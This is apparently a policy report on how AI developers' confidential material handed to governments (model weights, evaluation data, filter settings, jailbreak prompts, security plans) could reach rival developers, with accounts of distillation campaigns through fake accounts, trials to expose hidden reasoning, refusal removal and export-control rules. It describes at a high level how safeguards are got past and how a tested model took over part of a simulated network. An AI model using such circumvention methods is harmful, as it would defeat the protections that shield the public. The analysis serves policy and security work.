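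Training away a model's refusals can also be cheap. Simon Lermen and colleagues did it to one of Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023 for less than $200. In August 2025, OpenAI removed the refusals from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on dangerous biology and cyber tasks. Removing refusals exposes abilities that a model already has, so the danger to the public depends on which model leaks. GPT-6 Astra, which took over part of a simulated company network in AISI's tests, would be a much more dangerous model to lose.

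### Test results and answer keys

Evaluation data can help a competitor because testing and training overlap. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's full abilities, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a rival could use the same methods to improve its own model. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which developers have since built into some reasoning models. They add that anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability could use a good numerical test of that ability to measure progress. They argue from how the technology works and do not measure how much any leaked test has helped.

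A case in Anthropic's report comes closer to evidence. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to improve its models' cyber skills by turning public collections of software flaws into practice challenges, having another American company's model solve them, and using Claude mainly to grade the answers. A frontier developer's cyber evaluation already contains tasks, solutions and graded attempts, so access to one would have saved Zhipu much of that work.

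Full transcripts may be more useful to a rival than the questions, because they can include the model's complete reasoning. American developers hide that reasoning from customers, partly to stop competitors from training on it. An authority that obtained such transcripts would have the same kind of material that Chinese companies have allegedly tried to extract through thousands of fake accounts, though less of it.

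A competitor with only an answer key could train on the answers and report a better score without having a better model. That would mislead customers, and it could mislead governments if the test was about safety. Epoch thinks developers of open models may already tune them to public benchmarks, since these models tend to do worse on private ones. Hazardous answers could also help an attacker who has no model.

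### Safety and security documents

Zhipu first aimed its cyber campaign at Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model. After Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, it switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and the other company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker. Another company, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 trial requests to find which would expose Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A document listing filter thresholds and the prompts known to defeat them would have made most of those trials unnecessary. A criminal could use the same document to get dangerous help from the public version of the model.

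A rival could use a developer's security plan to steal other material, though the plan itself would not directly improve the rival's model. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until none did. With a developer's security plan, such a group would know which products to test against and which machines had the weakest protection. There appears to be no public case of someone using a leaked security plan to steal frontier weights, so the size of this risk is a matter of judgement.

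### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without any government's help. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American complaint is that Chinese companies do it with other developers' models, through fake accounts and in breach of the terms of service.

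Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to Lawfare. Its September report gave new counts:

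| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

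3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 857 requests per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in these attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its logs. The exchange counts may also overstate how much training material the companies obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges, but Anthropic does not say how many.

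OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It said nobody had broken into its systems. It linked a core group of users to Moonshot but was not sure that everyone involved belonged to the same group. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the busiest days of the campaign came too late to help with it.

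The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba had not answered questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back China's technology. Moonshot declined to comment in September, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

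On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Defending the technique does not address the accusation about fake accounts. The ministry's complaint of double standards is stronger, since many people accuse American developers of training on others' data without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out.

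It is much less clear how much the copying improved the Chinese models. In July, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence for distillation was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. The September reports describe in detail how answers were collected but do not measure what they contributed to the models. Anthropic says that Alibaba used transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Epoch lists a Qwen 3.5 model released on 16 February, 11 days after Opus 4.6. Those transcripts could hardly have shaped that version, though they may have shaped later ones.

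Weights would give a rival all of a model's abilities at once, whereas distillation produces an imitation and requires the rival to already have a decent model to train. Anthropic says its research found that the gains from distillation spread to biology and cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about them, and that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic published no figures. If the findings are right, distillation endangers the public in much the same way as leaked weights do, though with a weaker model.

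Distillation requires a large supply of the model's answers, which a company can collect itself or buy from resellers who have saved other people's exchanges, as SenseTime allegedly did. Such a supply is hard to find for a restricted model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the public. A foreign authority's access to an unreleased or restricted model would therefore be worth far more to a rival than access to a product anyone can buy.

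### How long the head start lasts

Leaked weights lose commercial value as competitors catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of four months since January. It measured each day's lag from the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The mean gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

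Four months is a reasonable starting point for most rivals, because any company with enough chips can download the best open model and run it. Suppose a rival is L months behind and receives a model's weights T months after release. Its head start over its own unaided progress is at most:

head start = L − T months, or zero if T is greater than L.

If a rival is four months behind and receives a model three months after its release, it gains one month. If it receives the model on release day, it gains four months. If an authority handed over the model a month before launch, the rival would gain five.

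The result depends heavily on L, the time by which open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of this lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

| Lag (L) | Weights at release | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
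| 4 months, general ability | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 months, stricter test | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 months, upper estimate for cyber skills | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data was imperfect. Epoch also notes that closed developers do not always release their best models. The measured lag already includes whatever Chinese companies gained from distillation, and Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. If American developers stopped the copying, L would probably grow, and so would the value of leaked weights.

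The formula treats the delivery as a single event. An authority that received every new model a month after release and passed each one on could keep the rival only about a month behind for as long as the arrangement lasted. The formula also assumes the rival can use the weights immediately, although it may need weeks to get the model running well on its own chips.

Some of the benefits would last after the model became outdated. Engineers who study the weights may learn design choices they can use in their next model. They could also distil the model on their own machines, without facing account bans or having its reasoning hidden from them. Alibaba and Zhipu allegedly used Claude to help build their training systems as well as to collect answers, and a rival with its own copy could do the same without Anthropic noticing.

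The calculation also leaves out misuse. A leaked model without safeguards that can break into networks remains dangerous after better models appear, as long as people are slow to patch their software. If an open-weight model of equal ability comes out, the leaked copy adds little to the danger, since attackers can download the open one.

Some of the material would stay useful for longer than the rest. OpenAI shut down the July campaign by 28 July, three days after its busiest period, so a prompt that defeats a hosted model's protections may stop working within days of the developer noticing it, though a rival that used it sparingly might be able to use it for longer. Security plans would probably stay useful for longer than prompts, because rebuilding a data centre takes more than a week.

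### The case for sharing safety documents

Many safety documents contain little that a competitor could exploit. Bucknall and colleagues judge that shared protocols, including developers' frameworks for assessing and limiting risks, carry little danger because they mostly record what all sides already know. Several frontier developers publish such frameworks anyway. Common definitions of an AI incident would also let countries compare incident records without exchanging model secrets.

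In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries would be safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. AI developers have a similar interest in their competitors' safety, because a dangerous model can harm people in any country.

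If distilled models do lack safeguards, that is another reason to share safety data. A company that has copied another's abilities needs its own safeguards, and the public benefits if they are good. But a company that knows how to build a filter may still not use it, and filters on its servers do not protect copies of the model that others run from published weights.

The comparison with nuclear safety devices is also limited because the American government chose what to tell the Soviet Union, while a developer answering a compulsory request may have to hand over material it would never have volunteered. Bucknall and colleagues accept that the specific measures protecting weights must stay confidential, and favour joint work on general security standards. They consider cooperation harder on evaluations than on protocols, although tests for bias or false statements are less sensitive than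 tests of cyberattack skills.

The same document often contains both useful and dangerous information. A report on a model could explain which risks the developer tested and what it found, while leaving out the prompts that got past the safeguards and the current filter settings. Other companies would lose little without those details, but a regulator may need them to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Because the EU's Code of Practice allows few redactions, the AI Office receives sensitive details that a developer could leave out of a version for other companies.

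## How material could pass from a state to a rival developer

Sensitive details that a developer gives to an authority can reach a rival if the authority deliberately passes them on, an official or outside expert takes them elsewhere, or someone breaks into the authority's systems.

For a state to pass material on deliberately, its government must want to help a company, and its officials must be willing to ignore or get round their duty of confidentiality. Someone who takes secrets to a new employer needs no government approval and may not intend any harm. Hackers from a country with an AI company could also steal files from a regulator, even if the regulator's own country has no such company to favour.

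An expert can remember how a filter works or which test a model failed, but weights would leave an authority only if someone copied the file, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers.

### Which states have a developer to help?

Ownership, finance, board seats, government contracts and legal duties can tie a developer to a state. The table covers these ties in four countries.

| Country | Ownership and finance | Board seats and people | Government contracts | Legal duty to assist |
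|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Local state funds have invested in Zhipu, and a state-backed entity took 1 per cent of a main ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 | The ByteDance stake came with a board seat | Zhipu sells to public bodies | Broad duty to support intelligence work |
| France | Bpifrance, the public investment bank, has invested in Mistral | No known government seat, but Cédric O, a former digital minister, became an adviser to Mistral | The armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral | Communications and encryption providers must help with authorised surveillance |
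| UAE | Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in G42, and the government funds the institute behind the Falcon models | G42's chairman is the national security adviser | G42 supplies government services | Security agencies have wide powers, with little public record of their use |
| United States | No known federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic | A former director of the National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board in 2024 | In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Communications providers must obey surveillance orders, and the government can direct some production in the name of defence |

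All four countries therefore have state-linked developers. The tie is closest in the UAE, where Sheikh Tahnoon could learn a secret as national security adviser and use it as chairman of G42, without any handover between organisations. DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder's hedge fund paid for its early models, with no known state investor, but Chinese law obliges it to assist the intelligence services, as it does state-owned companies.

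A government can threaten a developer even when the two have close ties. In February 2026, when Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to make the company drop its limits on military uses of Claude.

At least one democratic government has reportedly stolen secrets for a company it owned. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, said in 1991 that he had set up a unit to obtain foreign companies' technological and commercial secrets. A year earlier, the magazine L'Express had reported that agents inside IBM and Texas Instruments supplied secrets to Bull, a computer maker the French state then owned. This was espionage rather than misuse of a regulator's files, but it suggests that democratic governments, and not only authoritarian ones, might pass a foreign company's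 secrets to a national one.

### China's intelligence and data laws

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and individual in China to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". They must do so "in accordance with the law" and keep what they learn about that work secret. Intelligence agencies may demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", in China Justice Observer's translation. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the law makes clear that the agencies support the state's economic interests as well as the Communist Party's rule.

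The words "in accordance with the law" might limit these demands, and other articles forbid intelligence staff to exceed their powers or leak commercial secrets. But no Chinese company appears to have publicly challenged such a demand in court, so it is hard to say how much protection the words give.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to help the state, not the reverse, so it doesn't prove that China would hand foreign secrets to its companies, as critics often claim. It matters most when a Chinese company already holds a foreign developer's material, for instance as its cloud host.

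Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. The agencies must first go through a strict approval procedure. The law also requires companies to take technical measures to keep data safe (Article 27) and bars state bodies from leaking trade secrets they learn in their work (Article 38).

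Article 36 of China's Data Security Law would make a leak harder to prove. It bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval, as HROne's *China Data Security Law* explains. If American prosecutors suspected that a Chinese developer had received stolen weights, the best evidence would probably be on servers they could not search without Beijing's help.

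In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred organisations controlled from places where the company does not sell its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. Anthropic justified the ban by arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or assist intelligence services whatever their staff want, and that Chinese-controlled customers could use Claude to improve their own models.

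Anthropic's ownership rule depends on where an owner is based, whether or not a state holds shares, so it covers a wholly private Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. It might miss a company in which several Chinese investors each hold a small stake, although Anthropic can exclude that company if it concludes that they control it. The rule covers only customers, so it offers no protection when a government demands material and then shares it with a domestic developer.

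### Chinese licensing reviews and expert panels

The best-known allegations that a state took companies' secrets through official procedures come from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). USTR's *Chinese Technology Transfer Policies and Practices* (March 2018) described a Chinese policy of introducing, digesting, absorbing and "re-innovating" foreign technology. In the "digest" stage, the state works with domestic industry to collect, analyse and spread what it has acquired. This evidence is more relevant than Article 7 because it concerns how technology passes from the state to companies.

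The Office of the US Trade Representative concluded in a November 2018 update, which the National Security Archive has published, that China used ownership limits, administrative reviews and licensing to pressure American companies into transferring technology. FreightWaves reported that the update, drawing on a newspaper article, also said Chinese officials had filled regulatory panels with experts who "may pass secrets to Chinese competitors".

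A panel that includes people from a competitor's circle gives them an obvious opportunity to pass on what they learn, but USTR's wording is qualified by "may" and does not identify an expert who passed on a particular secret. Much of the evidence was also anonymous because companies feared retaliation. In a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council, 19 per cent of responding member companies said they had been asked to transfer technology in the previous year, and many of those requests came from business partners rather than officials.

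In 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported a case closer to the danger AI developers face. DuPont, an American chemicals company, suspected that a former Chinese partner was using its technology and had begun arbitration. In December 2017, Chinese antitrust investigators entered DuPont's Shanghai offices and demanded passwords to its worldwide research network. There is no public proof that the investigators gave anything to the former partner. However, they inspected DuPont's research during its dispute with that Chinese rival, and DuPont could not see what happened to the material afterwards.

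The Chinese government rejected the allegations, arguing in China Daily's *The facts and China's position on China-US trade friction* (2018) that foreign companies had transferred technology by voluntary contract and made large profits from it. In a 2019 white paper, available from the USC US-China Institute, it called the charges "utterly unfounded". The economist Daniel Gros also wrote in Project Syndicate's *The Myth of China's Forced Technology Transfer* that the effects of forced transfer were vastly overestimated.

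The voluntary-contract argument is stronger against complaints about joint ventures than against complaints about regulators, because a company can choose its business partner but not who reads its permit application. The US case against China at the World Trade Organization concerned licensing terms rather than expert panels, and it lapsed in 2021 without a ruling.

China's legal protections are a more substantial reply:

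- Since 2019, its Administrative Licensing Law has forbidden officials and expert reviewers to disclose an applicant's trade secrets without consent. There are exceptions for national security and major public interests.
- The Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, forbids officials to use administrative measures to force technology transfers.
- In a trade agreement of January 2020, China promised not to make American companies disclose sensitive technical information unnecessarily, according to USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet*. The agreement also bars outside experts who compete with a company, or have a financial interest in the outcome, from seeing what it submits.

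On paper, that ban is stricter than the EU's rules for model evaluators, which only require the Commission to consider commercial ties. But China had promised at least eight times since 2010 not to make technology transfer a condition of market access, and USTR found that the practice had continued. In April 2025, the State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* maintained that China had "scrupulously honored" the 2020 agreement. According to National Law Review, the same white paper says China prohibits forced technology transfer. The national security exception would particularly concern an AI developer, because a government could easily argue that it covers frontier AI.

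### Russian reviews of Western software

According to a Reuters investigation published in The Japan Times (2017), Cisco, IBM and SAP agreed to let Russian authorities examine the source code of security products, such as firewalls and antivirus programs, before selling them in Russia. The official purpose was to find back doors that foreign spies might have hidden in the code, but the inspections could also reveal weaknesses for Russian hackers to use.

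One Russian defence agency reviewed the code of 13 Western products from 1996 to 2013 and 28 in the following three years, according to Techdirt's *To Avoid Being Cut Out Of The Market* (2017):

13 ÷ 18 years ≈ 0.7 a year
28 ÷ 3 years ≈ 9.3 a year

Reviews thus became about 13 times as frequent.

Many of the source code reviews took place in "clean rooms", secure facilities meant to prevent copying. Several of the testing companies had current or past links to the Russian military, according to Fortune (2017). The head of one, Echelon, replied that his engineers worked in laboratories the software companies controlled, where nobody could alter or transfer the code. Fortune (2017) reported that October that Echelon had also examined ArcSight, a product the Pentagon used to detect cyberattacks. The American security company Symantec stopped allowing such reviews because it considered one laboratory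 too close to the Russian government, according to PYMNTS's *US Tech Companies Are Turning Over Source Code To Access Russian Market*.

The reviews and the military links are well documented, but Reuters did not identify a cyberattack that used knowledge from a review, or a Russian software company that benefited from one. An engineer who noticed a flaw while reviewing code in a clean room could remember it without copying anything, so the lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring. The commercial pressure is easier to establish, since companies that feared losing the Russian market mostly accepted the inspections. American officials had no legal power to stop them.

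### Early warnings about software flaws

Reports of unrepaired software flaws, like prompts that defeat an AI model's safeguards, are small and valuable to attackers. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more unrepaired flaws, but it inferred this from the timing.

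Security researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded in 2023 that the ministry shared the reports with a body whose partners included a private security company and a regional office of China's main civilian intelligence agency. If they are right, information passed from companies to the state and then to another company, although the recipient was not an obvious competitor of the original companies.

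Since September 2026, the EU has also required manufacturers to tell national response teams and ENISA within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are exploiting. This duty is narrower than China's, which also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

Microsoft gives security companies early notice of flaws so that they can prepare defences. In 2012 it accused one of them, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking a confidentiality agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese companies of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers, according to Claims Journal (2025). A global hacking campaign followed the suspected leak.

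The most recent suspected leak involved flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft warned its partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site. Some experts thought a leak by one of the partners was the most likely explanation. Any leak probably followed one of the first two warnings, since the third came on the day the attempts began. But a researcher had already demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so others may have learned of the flaws separately. Beijing denied any involvement in the hacking.

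Microsoft limited early access to warnings about flaws for participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, without waiting for proof of a leak, as Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported. Several Chinese companies could still take part in the programme but stopped receiving sample code that shows how an attack works, which reduced the harm a leak could do. An AI developer could similarly describe a weakness in its safeguards to an authority while withholding the prompt that exploits it, if the law allowed.

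### Officials who took secrets with them

The proof that officials carry confidential material out of regulators is firmer. In 2015 Brian Sweet left the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, for a job at KPMG, one of those auditors. He took confidential information about which audits the board planned to examine. Others at the board later supplied more, and KPMG staff reviewed and improved some of the audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating in staff exams.

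The KPMG case closely resembles a risk in AI evaluations. A developer that hired an evaluator who knew the next set of test questions could prepare its model for them. KPMG obtained its regulator's plans rather than a competitor's secrets, but an official who can take the first can usually take the second. No foreign state was involved, so friendly regulators can pose this risk as well as hostile ones.

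Officials can also profit from secrets without joining a company. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, used confidential information about drug approvals to trade shares and made more than $3.7 million. A court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2012. An official who saw a frontier model's unpublished test results could trade a listed developer's shares in the same way.

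### Break-ins at regulators

In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application for approval of their Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the stolen files appeared online the next month. The agency said the hackers had altered some of the emails before publication in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, citing unnamed sources, attributed break-ins at the agency to Russian and Chinese spies. No rival vaccine maker is publicly known to have used the documents.

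Like the AI Office when it receives a model report, the agency had a legitimate reason to read a company's secrets and a duty to protect them, but it still lost some of them. A thief could also alter a stolen AI safety report before publishing it, for example by changing a test result to make a model look more dangerous. The developer would then have to release more of its confidential records to prove that the report had been altered.

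In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and copied companies' results before publication. The commission alleged that traders made at least $4.1 million using the information. In January 2021, the US federal courts reported an apparent compromise of their electronic filing system, which held sealed documents, and moved the most sensitive filings to paper or isolated computers.

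A break-in does not always lead to a leak. The 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers hit the European Banking Authority, which took its email offline and later said it had found no sign of stolen data.

These cases do not yield a reliable estimate of how often authorities lose files, since some never discover or disclose a theft. The effect of adding authorities is easier to illustrate. Suppose that ten of them hold copies of the same weights, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing its copy in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is:

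1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure is an assumption. If the authorities used the same software, as many Exchange customers did, their risks would be correlated, which would make at least one theft less likely but several simultaneous thefts more likely. For weights, the first theft does most of the damage, because every copy is the same.

### Has AI material reached a rival this way?

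There is no publicly known case of weights or AI safety data reaching a rival developer after a legal request. This is weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because the EU sent its first compulsory requests only in August 2026 and no authority is publicly known to hold a copy of a closed frontier model's weights. A rival would also have strong reasons to hide what it received.

Weights have leaked after developers shared them voluntarily. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy publicly online. In January 2024 a compressed version of an older Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither leak is known to have come from a government, but both followed lawful access.

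A rival can also get secrets directly from a developer's staff. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing systems while building ties to AI companies in China. He did this without a regulator's help, and a state that wanted the same files might find it easier to recruit an employee than a foreign official.

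The precedents from ordinary software apply quite well to safety documents. Like Microsoft's early warnings, a list of prompts that defeat a model's filters is easy to send and loses its value once the developer fixes the problem. The Russian clean rooms are a good comparison for a filter's design or a security plan, which an expert can read and remember.

The cases involving source code and vaccine documents are less useful for weights. A clean room protects weights better than it protects source code, provided that nobody can connect a drive or send the file out. But a rival that gets a copy of the weights and has enough chips can use them almost at once, whereas a company with stolen vaccine documents would still need a factory and regulatory approval. The developer also can't issue an update that makes the stolen copy useless, whereas Microsoft can issue one to fix a flaw in its software.

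Detection would depend on what the rival did with the copy. Users helped identify the leaked Mistral model by noticing that its answers resembled those of a model the company sold. A rival that offered stolen weights to the public would risk being identified the same way. If it used them only to train its next model, or let a ministry run them privately, the original developer might never find out.

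## Laws that restrict handing material to a foreign government

A developer's home country may prohibit it from giving a foreign authority the material requested. In the United States, the main obstacle is export control, which treats some transfers of software and technical knowledge like shipments of goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Where its rules require a licence, a company must obtain one before making the transfer, and BIS can refuse to grant it.

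Export controls apply to sending a controlled item out of the country, and also to passing it from one foreign country to another or between holders within a foreign country. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A developer could therefore need a licence to let a French expert examine controlled weights in San Francisco.

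### The control on weights, 2025 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly limited exports of AI chips. It also added list entry 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, the control would not have covered even GPT-5. A companion rule extended the control to certain weights that companies produced abroad with American technology.

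Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told his officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

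The rule then remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the audit office in November 2025 whether the department's press release was itself a rule. Federal agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can overturn them.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies immediately, and the agency considers public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Just Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule*, lists what BIS deleted:

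- entry 4E091 and the licence requirement attached to it
- the companion rule on weights produced abroad
- a warning sign meant to help American cloud companies notice when a foreign company's US subsidiary might be training a model to send abroad
- the definition of "model weights"

Gayed writes for investors and welcomes the repeal, but law firms confirm the main deletions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that both the list entry and the companion rule have been removed.

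### What governs weights now

No entry on the control list currently mentions model weights. A closed model's weights probably fall into the catch-all category for technology and software that BIS regulates but does not list. A company can send items in that category to most countries without a licence. It needs one for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, for organisations on the government's restricted lists, and for certain uses, including work for Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Published weights are generally not subject to the regulations.

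An American developer therefore seems free to send its weights to the European Commission or the British government without asking the US government for permission. BIS could change this by sending the developer an is-informed letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation.

The November rule does affect models indirectly, through the chips that run them. Under its new section 744.24, suppliers of advanced chips and servers need a licence if they know that the equipment is going to a data centre that gives certain companies remote use of a large amount of computing power. The companies in question are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance, according to National Law Review (2026). An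 Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers also need a licence if the computing is used to train or supply models for such companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this requirement could cover a customer in a permitted country who trains a model there and provides it to a Chinese company. A cloud company's contract to train a model for a Chinese customer could therefore need a licence, but emailing finished weights to a European regulator would not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions chips and servers but not weights.

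### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government on frontier model releases. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used compulsion against Anthropic.

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. A company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that researchers had found one for Fable 5, the version of its newest model that Anthropic sold to the public. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow method that exposed a handful of minor software flaws. It said the government already knew of these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

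According to law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

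Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the earlier letter, issued another on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the new letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5, although Fable had the stricter safeguards. On the same day, another developer previewed a new generation of models and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. That developer was not known to have received an order.

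Foreign government testers were foreign persons, so the directive covered them. Britain's AISI would have lost any access it had to Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched the model off, and it was probably not among the American partners who regained access on 26 June. AISI tested Mythos 5 at some point, but it does not appear to have said whether the directive interrupted its work. It may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview, because Anthropic described the order as covering only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Mayer Brown writes more broadly of the "Mythos and Fable models". ENISA did not yet have access and was still negotiating for it.

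It is less clear how the restrictions ended. By September a successor, Fable 5.1, was available to the public, including AISI, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5, so the Commerce Department must have withdrawn the requirement, narrowed it or granted licences by then. This matters to foreign testers because Anthropic can decide for itself whom to admit if Commerce withdrew the requirement, whereas a licence can carry conditions and BIS can revoke it. The White House's request that month to keep new models from AISI until Americans had tested them suggests that officials no longer thought they needed a formal order.

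### Is using a model from abroad an export?

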